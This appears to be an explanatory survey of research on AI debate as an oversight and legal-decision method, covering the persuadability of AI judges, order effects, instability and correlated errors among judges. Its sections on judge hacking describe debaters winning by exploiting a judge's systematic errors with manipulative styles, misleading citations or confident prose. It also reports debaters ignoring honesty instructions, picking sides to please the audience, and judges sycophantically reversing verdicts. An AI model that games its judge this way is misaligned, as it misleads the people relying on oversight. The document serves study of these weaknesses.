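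## What happened when AI debaters argued questions that have no agreed answer?

When a question has no agreed answer, an experimenter can change who argues each side of the same case and see how often the verdict changes. Suttle and Lillis (2026) did this with real appeals in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, the closest test so far of AI debate on contested readings. Their AI judges tended to side with the more skilful advocate, and many changed their verdict when the two parties merely swapped places.

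### Fifteen appeals that divided the court

Suttle and Lillis wanted questions on which competent lawyers disagree, so they chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from US federal appeal courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. An AI model summarised each case. Four other models then acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers chose these four because preliminary tests had suggested that some were much more persuasive than others. Each advocate wrote five arguments for each side of each case from the facts alone, and five more after reading a summary of the arguments in the real case. This produced 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words each.

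Suttle and Lillis tested 20 judges in 24,000 trials. Some of the judges were the same model given different amounts of time to reason. In each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates, and then named the party that a court in that country should find for.

This is a limited form of debate, because neither advocate could reply to the other. That may matter little in practice, since replies changed almost no verdicts when Elasky and colleagues tested finished models on programming problems. But the theorems depend on the opponent's ability to answer. The advocates were also ordinary models prompted to make the strongest honest argument they could, and had not been trained with rewards for winning debates. The results are therefore evidence about the one-off procedure a court might use, but only weak evidence about debate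 as a training method.

A dissent is only a rough sign of a contested reading, because court judges also split over whether the evidence supports a finding or whether a party objected in time. The AI judges also did not have the statute. They had only a three-paragraph summary of the facts and a statement of the legal question, so an argument about exact wording could draw only on what the summary, the advocates or the judge's own memory supplied.

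### How much did the advocate matter?

Persuadability is how far a judge's verdict depends on who argues a side when the case stays the same. For one pair of advocates, Suttle and Lillis calculate it as

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where n is the number of times the two advocates met before that judge, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of times each of them won. If they meet 100 times and one wins 75, persuadability is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. It is 0 if each wins half the time and 0.5 if one always wins. Adding 0.5 to the figure gives the stronger advocate's win rate. Chance decided which side each advocate argued, so an advocate could not build up a high win rate just by getting the better cases.

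Every judge was persuadable to a statistically significant degree. Across all pairings, the stronger advocate typically won 58 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. In the most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won 63 to just over 90 per cent of the time.

In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle warns that judges like these would favour whoever can afford the best advocate. Court judges may do the same, but nobody has run this test on them, so we don't know whether the AI judges are easier or harder to sway. The original form of AI debate avoids part of the problem because a model argues against a copy of itself. The win rates apply more directly to a lawsuit in which each party uses its own model.

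A persuadability of 0 would not be ideal either, because there is no point in hearing both sides if nothing they say can change the verdict. Suttle and Lillis do not think there is a correct figure. They regard how much persuadability is too much as a political question about what we expect from courts.

### Judges that nobody can persuade

The least persuadable judge was GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, one of the weakest models in the experiment. This would be surprising if low persuadability were a sign of independent judgment.

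Three imaginary judges must decide whether the truck may stay on its pedestal. The first is sure that the rule's wording should govern and orders the truck out whatever anyone argues. The second cannot follow the arguments and tosses a coin. The third always finds for the advocate who speaks first. If the advocates argue each side equally often and speak first equally often, each wins about half the time before every judge. All three judges therefore have a persuadability of about 0, even though only the first is exercising any judgement about the law.

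Reversing the order of the parties distinguishes the three judges. The first never changes its verdict, the second changes it half the time, and the third changes it every time. When Suttle and Lillis repeated their trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order reversed, between 11 and 58 per cent of the results changed, depending on the judge.

They also tested one-sided arguments. A judge first decided the case without any arguments, then reread the facts with a single argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the party it had ruled against. The table shows both tests for six of the judges, with the three large commercial models at their higher reasoning settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last two columns because Google had withdrawn the older model.

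| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate in the most lopsided pairing | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Verdict changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Small | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

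Mistral Small was swayed by three quarters of the one-sided arguments and GPT-5.1 by about a sixth, although the two appear about equally independent from the first column alone. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the large commercial models were hard to persuade because they had formed their own view of the case. The small models were apparently persuaded by almost any argument, so two opposing arguments cancelled out and something else decided the verdict. DeepSeek-chat was easy to sway but could tell the stronger advocate from the weaker, which is why the stronger one won so often.

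Chance caused some of the reversals. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decided the same case repeatedly without arguments, it gave its usual answer 92 per cent of the time. Two runs of a judge that consistent can disagree up to 15 per cent of the time, which is more than the 11 per cent of Gemini's verdicts that changed with the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 18 per cent of its verdicts with the order, but it gave its usual answer 97 per cent of the time, so chance would account for at most 6 of those 18 percentage points. Suttle and Lillis say that order had a substantial effect on almost every judge, which is convincing for Claude but not for Gemini. A few judges also had a steady preference for one position. Mistral Small, for example, found for the party named first only 35 per cent of the time.

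The order of evidence can affect human judges too. In an experiment with six simplified Polish criminal cases, participants, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, rated the defendant as more likely to be guilty when the incriminating evidence came last. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, later gave the same cases to AI models. Order also affected GPT-4o's ratings, but had less effect on the newer GPT-5.2's. Telling the models to deliberate carefully or to think like a legal expert did not reliably help. These cases concerned guilt rather than the meaning of a text, but a debate over a clause also has to present one side first.

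In a second version of the one-sided trials, the judge saw its own earlier decision before a user put the opposing argument to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then changed its verdict 55 per cent of the time, up from 11 per cent, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning did so 88 per cent of the time, up from 29 per cent. Suttle and Lillis put this down to sycophancy, meaning that models trained to be helpful tend to agree with the user. An AI assistant that has given an arbitrator an opinion might drop it as soon as one party objects. When two parties argue opposite sides, there is no single user to agree with, and the problem largely goes away. This is a reason to prefer debate over consultancy even when nobody knows the right answer.

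### The same question asked twenty times

An AI judge can contradict itself even when the question and settings stay the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals in which the court had split two to one. An AI model reduced each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that other models would not recognise the case. The researchers then put each question to three leading models of the time, asking each model 20 times in identical words, with the settings that should make answers most repeatable.

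Over 20 attempts at each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable, meaning it named each party the winner at least once, on 10.6 per cent of the questions. GPT-4o was unstable on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4 per cent. The test is strict, because a model that favours one party 95 per cent of the time still has about a 64 per cent chance of naming the other at least once in 20 attempts. Many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini were mild cases like this. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received, although users could not turn down its randomness.

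On some questions, the models' answers were much more evenly split. One such question came from a case in which Colorado had refused to release records of traffic and alcohol-related charges to people who wanted to advertise to the defendants. Two lawyers and the director of a recovery programme argued that this violated their freedom of speech. GPT-4o gave its more common answer 12 times out of 20, Claude 11 times, and Gemini split 10 to 10. All three splits fall between one third and two thirds, the range in which no answer counts as correct under the theorem on doubly-efficient debate.

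The Colorado case depended on whether the restriction went further than the state's interest required. Models upheld the restriction when they concluded that it did not, and struck it down when they concluded that it did. A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. A court judge who received only one of the two answers could not have known about the other. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge who lost his post after settling a custody dispute by tossing a coin. Although an AI judge gives good reasons for its answer, a single run on a question like Colorado's is about as random as that coin toss.

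They also compared the models' answers with the real outcomes and called the result accuracy. The three models matched the court between 46 and 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. This is poor evidence that the models misread the law, because one vote had decided each of these appeals and a different panel might well have gone the other way. The models agreed with each other more often, between 70 and 79 per cent of the time. This may be because the summaries favoured one side, or because similar training gave the models similar leanings.

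The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent. Still, in any study of persuasion on hard cases, a judge's verdict that changes after a debate might also have changed without one. Before crediting the arguments, researchers need to measure how often the verdict changes when the judge is asked the same question again without a debate.

A split appeal can be about many things, but Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested AI models directly on the meaning of words. They gave 15 models 138 short disputes about insurance contracts. In one example, a contractor insured for "landscaping" installs an in-ground trampoline in a family's garden, and a child is injured on it. The models had to decide whether the insurance covers the claim, given how ordinary English speakers would understand "landscaping". A US federal judge had asked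 AI models a similar question while deciding the real case behind this example.

Each dispute came in nine wordings, and small changes, such as ending with "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", could reverse a model's answer. The answers were also at best moderately correlated with those of 1,338 American English speakers who had read the same disputes. For a lawyer who thinks that a contract means what most ordinary readers take it to mean, such a survey is close to ground truth. The experiment included no debate, so it does not show whether arguments would have made the models' answers more consistent. But a model is a poor starting point for a debate judge if its reading of "landscaping" can depend on the order of "yes" and "no".

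### What made one advocate stronger than another?

GPT-5.1 may have won because it found legal points that the other advocates missed, in which case the judges were right to favor it, or because it made the same points in smoother prose. Suttle and Lillis looked for ways to separate legal content from rhetorical form.

In one test, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argued against itself. Each model wrote the submissions for both sides, but read a summary of the arguments in the real case for only one of them. Four judges decided each model's debates, and the better-informed side won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51 to 68 per cent. GPT-4o benefited more than GPT-5.1, as one would expect if the weaker advocate had been missing good points. So the content of the arguments made some difference, though only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own. Giving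 every advocate the real arguments did little to close the gap between strong and weak ones. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a significant amount.

The researchers also compared US cases with Irish ones. AI models have probably read far more US law than Irish law, so an AI judge that responds to legal content should find it easier to recognise the better argument in a US case. Persuadability was higher in the US cases in 34 of 40 comparisons. But there were only five cases from each country, and the US cases may have given a good advocate more room to persuade the judge.

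Two law graduates then read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair on the same side of the same case, and chose the one more likely to persuade a court judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The graduates' ratings are a weak standard because they barely agreed, but the mismatch means GPT-4o may have lost for reasons a lawyer would not count against it. In this study, a "stronger" advocate is one that AI judges prefer, and lawyers might rank the four differently.

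Suttle and Lillis classified the main argument in each submission as being about the text, its purpose, precedent, or fit with the rest of the law. With the types of the first and last arguments held fixed, submissions that relied mainly on purpose had about a third lower odds of winning than those that relied mainly on text. GPT-5.1 made purpose its main argument in 36 per cent of submissions, and the other three advocates did so in 55 to 66 per cent. If AI judges do discount arguments from purpose, the debater arguing for the truck's removal under the park rule starts with an advantage.

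Suttle and Lillis are cautious about this, because an advocate may turn to purpose when the text doesn't support its side. The weak case would then explain both the choice of argument and the defeat. The classification is also uncertain, because an AI model did most of it and matched the reference labels for the main argument only half the time. To test for such a bias, someone would have to give the judges text-based and purpose-based arguments for the same side of the same case.

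### Debaters with beliefs of their own

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked AI debaters which side they thought was right, a question nobody put to the legal advocates. The same group later ran the study of judges who held false beliefs. The debate questions were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue their work after learning that the military will probably use it for mass destruction. The researchers asked four models each question several times, in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which each model's answer stayed the same, and treated that answer as the model's belief.

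A debater then read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with it, and chose a side to argue. A model that put duty above revenge, for example, might read that the judge was vindictive and believed in vigilante justice. Debaters often switched to the side that such a judge would favour, but when they read no description, they rarely chose the side they disagreed with. The judge in the description was fictional, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that judged the debates, was instructed to be objective.

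The original design for debate also lets debaters choose their answers, but these debaters chose with the audience in mind. If a debater knew that a particular court judge always follows the dictionary, it might well argue for removing the truck, and the court could not learn from that choice which reading the debater thought better.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the questions were not very contested. The study kept only the questions on which every model was consistent, which probably removed many of the hardest ones. One that remained was whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. On a question like that, the side a debater believes is also easier to defend, and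 the debate's judge probably believes it too. The debaters may have won for those reasons, not because the judge could detect insincerity.

Another model, GPT-5-chat, then compared individual arguments without knowing which ones matched the writer's belief. It rated arguments that went *against* the writer's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they doubt this explanation carries over from people to AI. The two findings also come from different raters, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-5-chat, which may use different standards. In either case, a well-written argument for a reading is not good evidence that its author believes that reading.

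The debate format also affected the results. When debaters took turns, the second could answer the first in every round and had the last word, and the judge favoured it in five of the six pairings of models. Having both debaters submit their arguments at the same time removes this advantage. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), the format also changed which models seemed hard to persuade. Two or three models discussed 1,000 everyday quarrels from an internet forum and tried to agree on who was to blame, without a judge. When they answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3.1 per cent of cases, while the other models changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent. When they spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 was one of the two models that tended to follow whoever had spoken before, so a measure of how persuadable a model is applies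 only to the procedure used to obtain it.

In Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates, the judge decided each question 24 times, with different debaters and argument orders. On average, it chose the same answer 84.5 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's own beliefs played a large part, but they did not ask it the questions before the debates, so it is unclear whether the arguments ever changed its answers. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) objects that debate studies on ambiguous moral questions do not examine whether the verdicts are justifiable. A judge could answer consistently for reasons that a good lawyer would reject.

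## Can a debater win by exploiting the judge's errors?

A model trained on debates is rewarded only for winning. If the judge keeps making the same kind of mistake, the model can win by triggering it, whether or not it has the better case. Researchers call this judge hacking.

### How a rare mistake becomes a strategy

Asking a judge the same question repeatedly averages out its random errors but not its systematic ones. Suppose an AI judge handles disputes about park rules well, except that it always believes a debater who cites a dictionary from the year the council made the rule. If only 2 in 100 ordinary arguments cite one, the judge could easily score 98 per cent in a test. But a debater in training will eventually cite such a dictionary, win, and do it again. After enough rounds, most of its arguments may cite one, and the test score is then a poor guide to how reliable the judge's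 verdicts are.

Instructing a debater to argue honestly does not prevent it from exploiting the judge's errors. In the experiment on debate training in mathematics, Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. Early in training the critic often conceded, but later it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to attack. The reward also led a solver told to give wrong answers to ignore that instruction and solve the problems, probably because that was the easier way to win. So whether training makes a debater more honest depends on what wins most easily with that judge. A correct solution has an advantage in mathematics, but there may be no correct reading in the case of the truck on its pedestal.

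Carro and colleagues describe a theoretical paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), on debates that split a question into smaller ones. It argues that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a jury with varied members might reduce the risk. The paper focuses on the worst case, where a hostile debater picks, from all the claims the argument could be steered towards, the one on which the judge is weakest. The judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on that claim.

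A jury helps if its members have different weaknesses. If one of three judges is swayed by technical language, another by length and the third by a confident tone, a debater that uses only one of these tricks loses 2–1, while one that uses two wins. This makes the jury harder to exploit than a single judge, but a debater trained against the whole jury could still learn to combine tricks, and if all three judges shared a weakness, it would need only one. Carro and colleagues' own tests of juries don't settle how much protection a jury gives, because their debaters argued fixed statements and weren't trained to beat the jury.

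The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants researchers to study such errors in people. Its *Cognitive Science* lists questions such as whether training improves when confident raters count for more, whether pooling or discussing judgements helps, and whether extra time to reflect is worthwhile. Carro and colleagues found that human judges who had read a debate were right 61 per cent of the time overall, but 74 per cent of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. This is some evidence for giving confident judges more weight, but that would no longer be sensible if a debater learned to make judges feel confident. In the same study, consultancy raised people's confidence without making them more accurate.

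AISI also asks whether people can use surface features such as tone and crispness to tell if an AI expert is trustworthy, as they sometimes can with human experts. A debater rewarded for winning would have an incentive to imitate those features.

### Detective stories with a known culprit

The most direct test on people is by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story most often blamed. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four styles, each meant to exploit a known human bias. The styles used length, technical-sounding language, faulty logic or early framing of the evidence. Each story had one plain debate and two versions of each style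 for each side, which made 68 debates in total. Each of the 369 participants read one debate without having read the story, then said which suspect they thought was guilty.

The styles moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or the innocent suspect. In an otherwise even contest, the manipulating side would win about 59 per cent of the time.

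No single style had a statistically significant effect, although all four estimates were in the same direction, from 7.1 to 11.1 points. The largest was for length, but the longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so readers may have been responding to that reason.

Liu and colleagues had also screened the debates on six AI judges. They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of the six towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and otherwise they wrote it again. The 8.6 points therefore come from selected texts and probably overstate the effect of these styles in an average speech. The selection is less of a problem when the result is used as evidence about training, because training also selects for whatever moves the judge, and over far more attempts.

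A more serious limit is that the opponent never answered the manipulated speeches. The researchers left the opponent's turns unchanged, so its rebuttal responded to the plain version of the argument. The experiment shows that style can sway people when nobody points it out, but it didn't test whether an opponent could undo the effect, which debate relies on.

The judges also had little else to base their decisions on. They were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second, which averages out to barely better than chance. Speaking order may not explain the whole gap, since each story had a fixed order and some stories may have been harder. Khan and colleagues' human judges did far better with verified quotations. Style would probably matter less to judges who could check more.

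Only 30 per cent of participants could say which side the researchers had manipulated. Of those who could, 48 per cent had voted for that side, compared with 63 per cent of the rest. Spotting the manipulation may have protected people from it, but the researchers asked about manipulation after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

People who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave other explanations. That is encouraging for disputes about facts, but not for the dispute about the truck, where both sides agree on the facts.

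Earlier work gives some reason not to exaggerate the danger. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* examined mistaken verdicts and found that judges had more often missed a clear argument from the honest debater than fallen for rhetoric. But the debaters were people who had not spent thousands of rounds learning what worked on those judges.

### Misleading authorities and confident prose

A debater could also exploit a judge's errors about citations, since legal arguments depend heavily on citing the right source. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models use sources in law and in medicine. Medical models reliably did better when given verified sources. Legal models had trouble distinguishing useful citations from misleading ones, and tended to accept false information that looked authoritative even when it conflicted with their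 existing knowledge. Superficial formatting also affected them. Larger models were more prone to these errors, so replacing an AI judge with a larger one might not help.

Molfetta and colleagues did not test debates, and an opponent could expose some of these errors. Suppose the debater defending the memorial cites a 1934 regulation that exempts monuments from the park rule. The opponent finds proof that the council repealed the regulation in 1972 and shows it to the judge. The first debater then gains nothing from the citation, and in training it would learn to stop using sources like that.

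This works only if the judge reads the repeal. Elasky and colleagues advise anyone using debate on a new kind of question to first find out whether the judge checks criticisms or simply takes the critic's word for them. A judge that believes whatever looks official might believe an opponent's invented repeal just as readily. Looking up every citation in a database before the judge sees it would be safer than relying on either debater.

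A debater can also cite a precedent that is real, current and correctly quoted, but claim that it covers more than it does. The opponent can show the judge what the court decided, though lawyers could still disagree about how far the ruling extends.

A judge's preference for confident technical prose is much harder to correct because the prose need not contain a false statement. The opponent can tell the judge that Latin phrases prove nothing, and the judge can agree but still find them impressive. If debaters have a word limit, objecting also leaves the opponent less space for its own case. An opponent rewarded for winning will probably do better by copying the style than by objecting to it.

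Some of a judge's preferences are not clearly errors. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision, counting biased judgement separately from plural and contested values. A judge's preference for dictionary meanings could belong under either heading. A debater who opens with a definition before such a judge is exploiting a bias if the text's purpose should govern, but arguing well if its wording should. Lawyers who disagree about the method of interpretation will therefore disagree about whether the debater exploited an error. They can still agree that formatting, length and repealed regulations shouldn't decide a case, so they can tell that a judge swayed by these has erred without knowing which reading is right.

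### A rising win rate

Suppose a court trains a debater on old disputes, and the debater's win rate against an early version of itself rises from 50 to 70 per cent. The debater may have learned to find relevant decisions or to imitate the style of a supreme court, and the judge's verdicts would look the same either way. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, accuracy fell while rewards rose, and the researchers could tell only by checking the answer key.

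Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that the problem is structural when a model trains on its own verdicts without reference answers, because those verdicts do not reliably track whether an answer is correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly concludes that human approval does not indicate correctness on research tasks that are hard to supervise.

A steady win rate isn't reassuring either, because when a model debates a copy of itself, both sides can change their tactics completely and still win as often as before. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched solvers against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. The solver kept improving against any given critic until about 40 per cent of the way through training, after which the gains became inconsistent. These matches are a good way to find out when the debaters have stopped learning,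 but they can't show what the debaters have learned, because the same judge decides them.

The judge's written answers can suggest that it is being fooled, but their length alone is not a reliable sign. In the runs without a critic, the answers shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial as the solver learned to fool the judge. A court could watch for such changes, but when the judge was deliberately weakened, its answers got shorter in every version of the experiment, including the one in which its verdicts held up best.

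One might instead estimate in advance how often judges make systematic errors, and design the debate to tolerate errors at that rate. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, wants protocols that withstand systematic error as well as noise, and that rely on assumptions about people that experiments can verify. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked how any experiment could verify the assumed error rate when many of the questions we would want people to answer have no source of ground truth. This objection seems right for contested readings. Researchers could measure how often court judges overlook a repealed regulation, but not how often they choose the wrong theory of interpretation.

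### When both debaters know the tricks

A defender of debate can reply that judge hacking should cancel out. The debaters are equally skilled, so any trick available to one is available to the other.

In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, a debater can gain by using a manipulative style, which shifts the odds of winning by a fixed amount. Suppose an honest debater would win 60 per cent of debates in which neither side uses such a style. If only the opponent uses one as strong as those in the experiment, the honest debater's win rate falls to about 51 per cent. If both sides use one with equal effect, the rate returns to 60 per cent. Liu and colleagues never had both sides use a style at once, so they did not test whether the effects cancel in practice.

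Some evidence from mathematics suggests that a contest between two manipulative debaters can still be useful. When Kenton and colleagues let the solver reply to the bluffing critic, the solver used bold type, capital letters and accusations. But the weakened judge paid more attention to the mathematical details than it did without the reply, perhaps because it still had something to check.

Equal skill does not guarantee that the better-informed debater can convince the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic on fixed solutions. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Irving and Askell suggested in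 2019 that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of capability. Below that level, two skilled debaters may just confuse the judge more.

Tricks that are equally likely to help either side add noise to the judge's decisions. Suppose the better case wins 80 per cent of the debates that the judge decides on the merits, but the judge decides four debates in ten on style, which is equally likely to favour either side. The better case then wins only 68 per cent of all debates. Over thousands of rounds, training still rewards the better case more often than the worse one, so the model can learn, though more slowly. In a single lawsuit, the errors can't average out, and the chance that the side with the better case loses has risen from 20 to 32 per cent.

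Giving both sides equally skilled debaters cannot correct a judge's bias toward one reading. If the judge always sides with whoever cites a dictionary definition, the debater arguing for the truck's removal can cite one, and the debater defending the memorial has no equivalent. If two copies of the same model take turns on each side, each will win half the debates, but the judge will rule for removal every time.

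## What if the debaters and the judge share the same blind spot?

A debate can only test readings that somebody has thought of. So far, the dispute over the truck has been about whether to follow the words of the park rule or its purpose. Suppose there is a third reading, that the rule binds visitors but not the council that made it. The council approved the memorial, so on this reading the truck may stay regardless of what "vehicle" means. If this is the best reading and neither the debaters nor the judge think of it, they have a shared blind spot, meaning an error or omission common to all three.

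### Who notices the neglected reading?

If only one debater notices the third reading, it has a strong incentive to raise it when defending the memorial, since the opponent has no answer ready, but it will keep quiet when arguing for removal. A court can reduce this problem by running the debate twice with the sides swapped, so that the debater has a reason to raise the reading in one of the two debates.

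If both debaters notice the argument about the council's position but the judge does not, the memorial's defender will raise it and the judge can then consider it. The difficulty arises when the judge hears the argument and gives it no credit. A debater that uses 50 of its 150 words on the council's position will then lose more often than one that uses them on the point that a parked truck makes no noise. In training, the model would learn to drop the argument, even if it could still say, when asked, that the reading the argument supports is the best one. Losing a good argument this way differs from judge hacking, which fills a debate with bad arguments that the judge likes.

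If only the judge notices a reading, the judge can base the decision on it, but neither debater will have tested it. A court judge would normally invite both parties to address the point, and a debate protocol could allow the same. The debaters could also learn the reading in training, but only if one of them happens to try it and wins.

If nobody notices the blind spot, the reward gives the debaters no incentive to correct it. Debate is zero-sum, so leaving out an argument hurts a debater only if the opponent exploits the omission. When both sides leave out the same argument, neither is worse off, and more rounds would not give either a reason to look for it. The transcript would look the same as if there were nothing more to find.

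Many debate experiments, including those by Kenton, Carro, Elasky and their colleagues, use copies of one model for both sides. This keeps the debaters equally skilled but makes a shared blind spot more likely, because both copies will usually miss the same things.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had models choose the better of the same two responses several times, with some randomness in each attempt, and measured how similar each model's answers were. For Qwen3 models, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means every attempt fails on the same questions. Taking the majority of five answers raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. The correlation was lower for MiniMax models, at 0.66 to 0.71.

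### Do different models make different mistakes?

Models from different companies can share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when different companies had developed them.

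Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark the others. Where that model's answer was wrong, this method marked right answers as wrong, so it underrated models that were more accurate than the marking model. This resembles the judge who gives no credit to the third reading, but nobody in this experiment argued for the right answer, and a good debater might have changed some of the marks.

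*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. Judges also favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent against 41 per cent). A debater that shares the judge's mistakes might have the same advantage without having learned any tricks.

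### How many judges is a panel worth?

Adding judges seems an obvious remedy, but it helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose that n judges are equally accurate, that the errors of any two have correlation ρ, and that the variance of one judge's errors is σ². The variance of the panel's average error is then

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the judges are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is just σ² / n, which shrinks steadily as the panel grows. To find the number m of independent judges that would do as well, set σ² / m equal to the expression above. This gives

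m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.9) = 9 / 8.2, or about 1.1 independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is also about 1.1.

A correlation of 0.9 is realistic for copies of one Qwen3 model but too high for a mixed panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. When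 all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, about one in 5,000 unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. This is a discouraging sign for debate, which relies on written reasoning, though the models in this test had no opponent to answer.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two chatbot replies. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, making the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

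Small models have this problem too. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), combining them into juries of three raised accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points, and accuracy fell in every configuration where the judges discussed their verdicts.

All these figures come from general judging tasks, not law. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the answers counted as errors may have been defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on sentences where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed.

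### The same wrong answer in law

Models also make the same mistakes on legal questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Some of that overlap is chance, because each question had only three wrong options. The models' majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time.

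Every model missed the same five questions. Two depended on a "both" or "none" option, one needed a document that the models had not seen, and one was ambiguous. The fifth was about when the criminal law begins to protect life, and Manrique and colleagues attribute the models' answers to contested doctrine. When all 15 models give the same "wrong" answer to a question like that, they may share a blind spot, or they may favour the other side of a real dispute. We can't tell which from the answer key, because it records only one side.

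Purushothama and colleagues found a different pattern when they put insurance disputes to 15 models. Several models gave nearly the same answer whatever the dispute. In all 138 cases, one Llama model answered that the policy did not cover the claim, while a Gemma model answered that it did in 131. These two models don't appear to share a reading, and their answers probably depended little on the wording of the policies.

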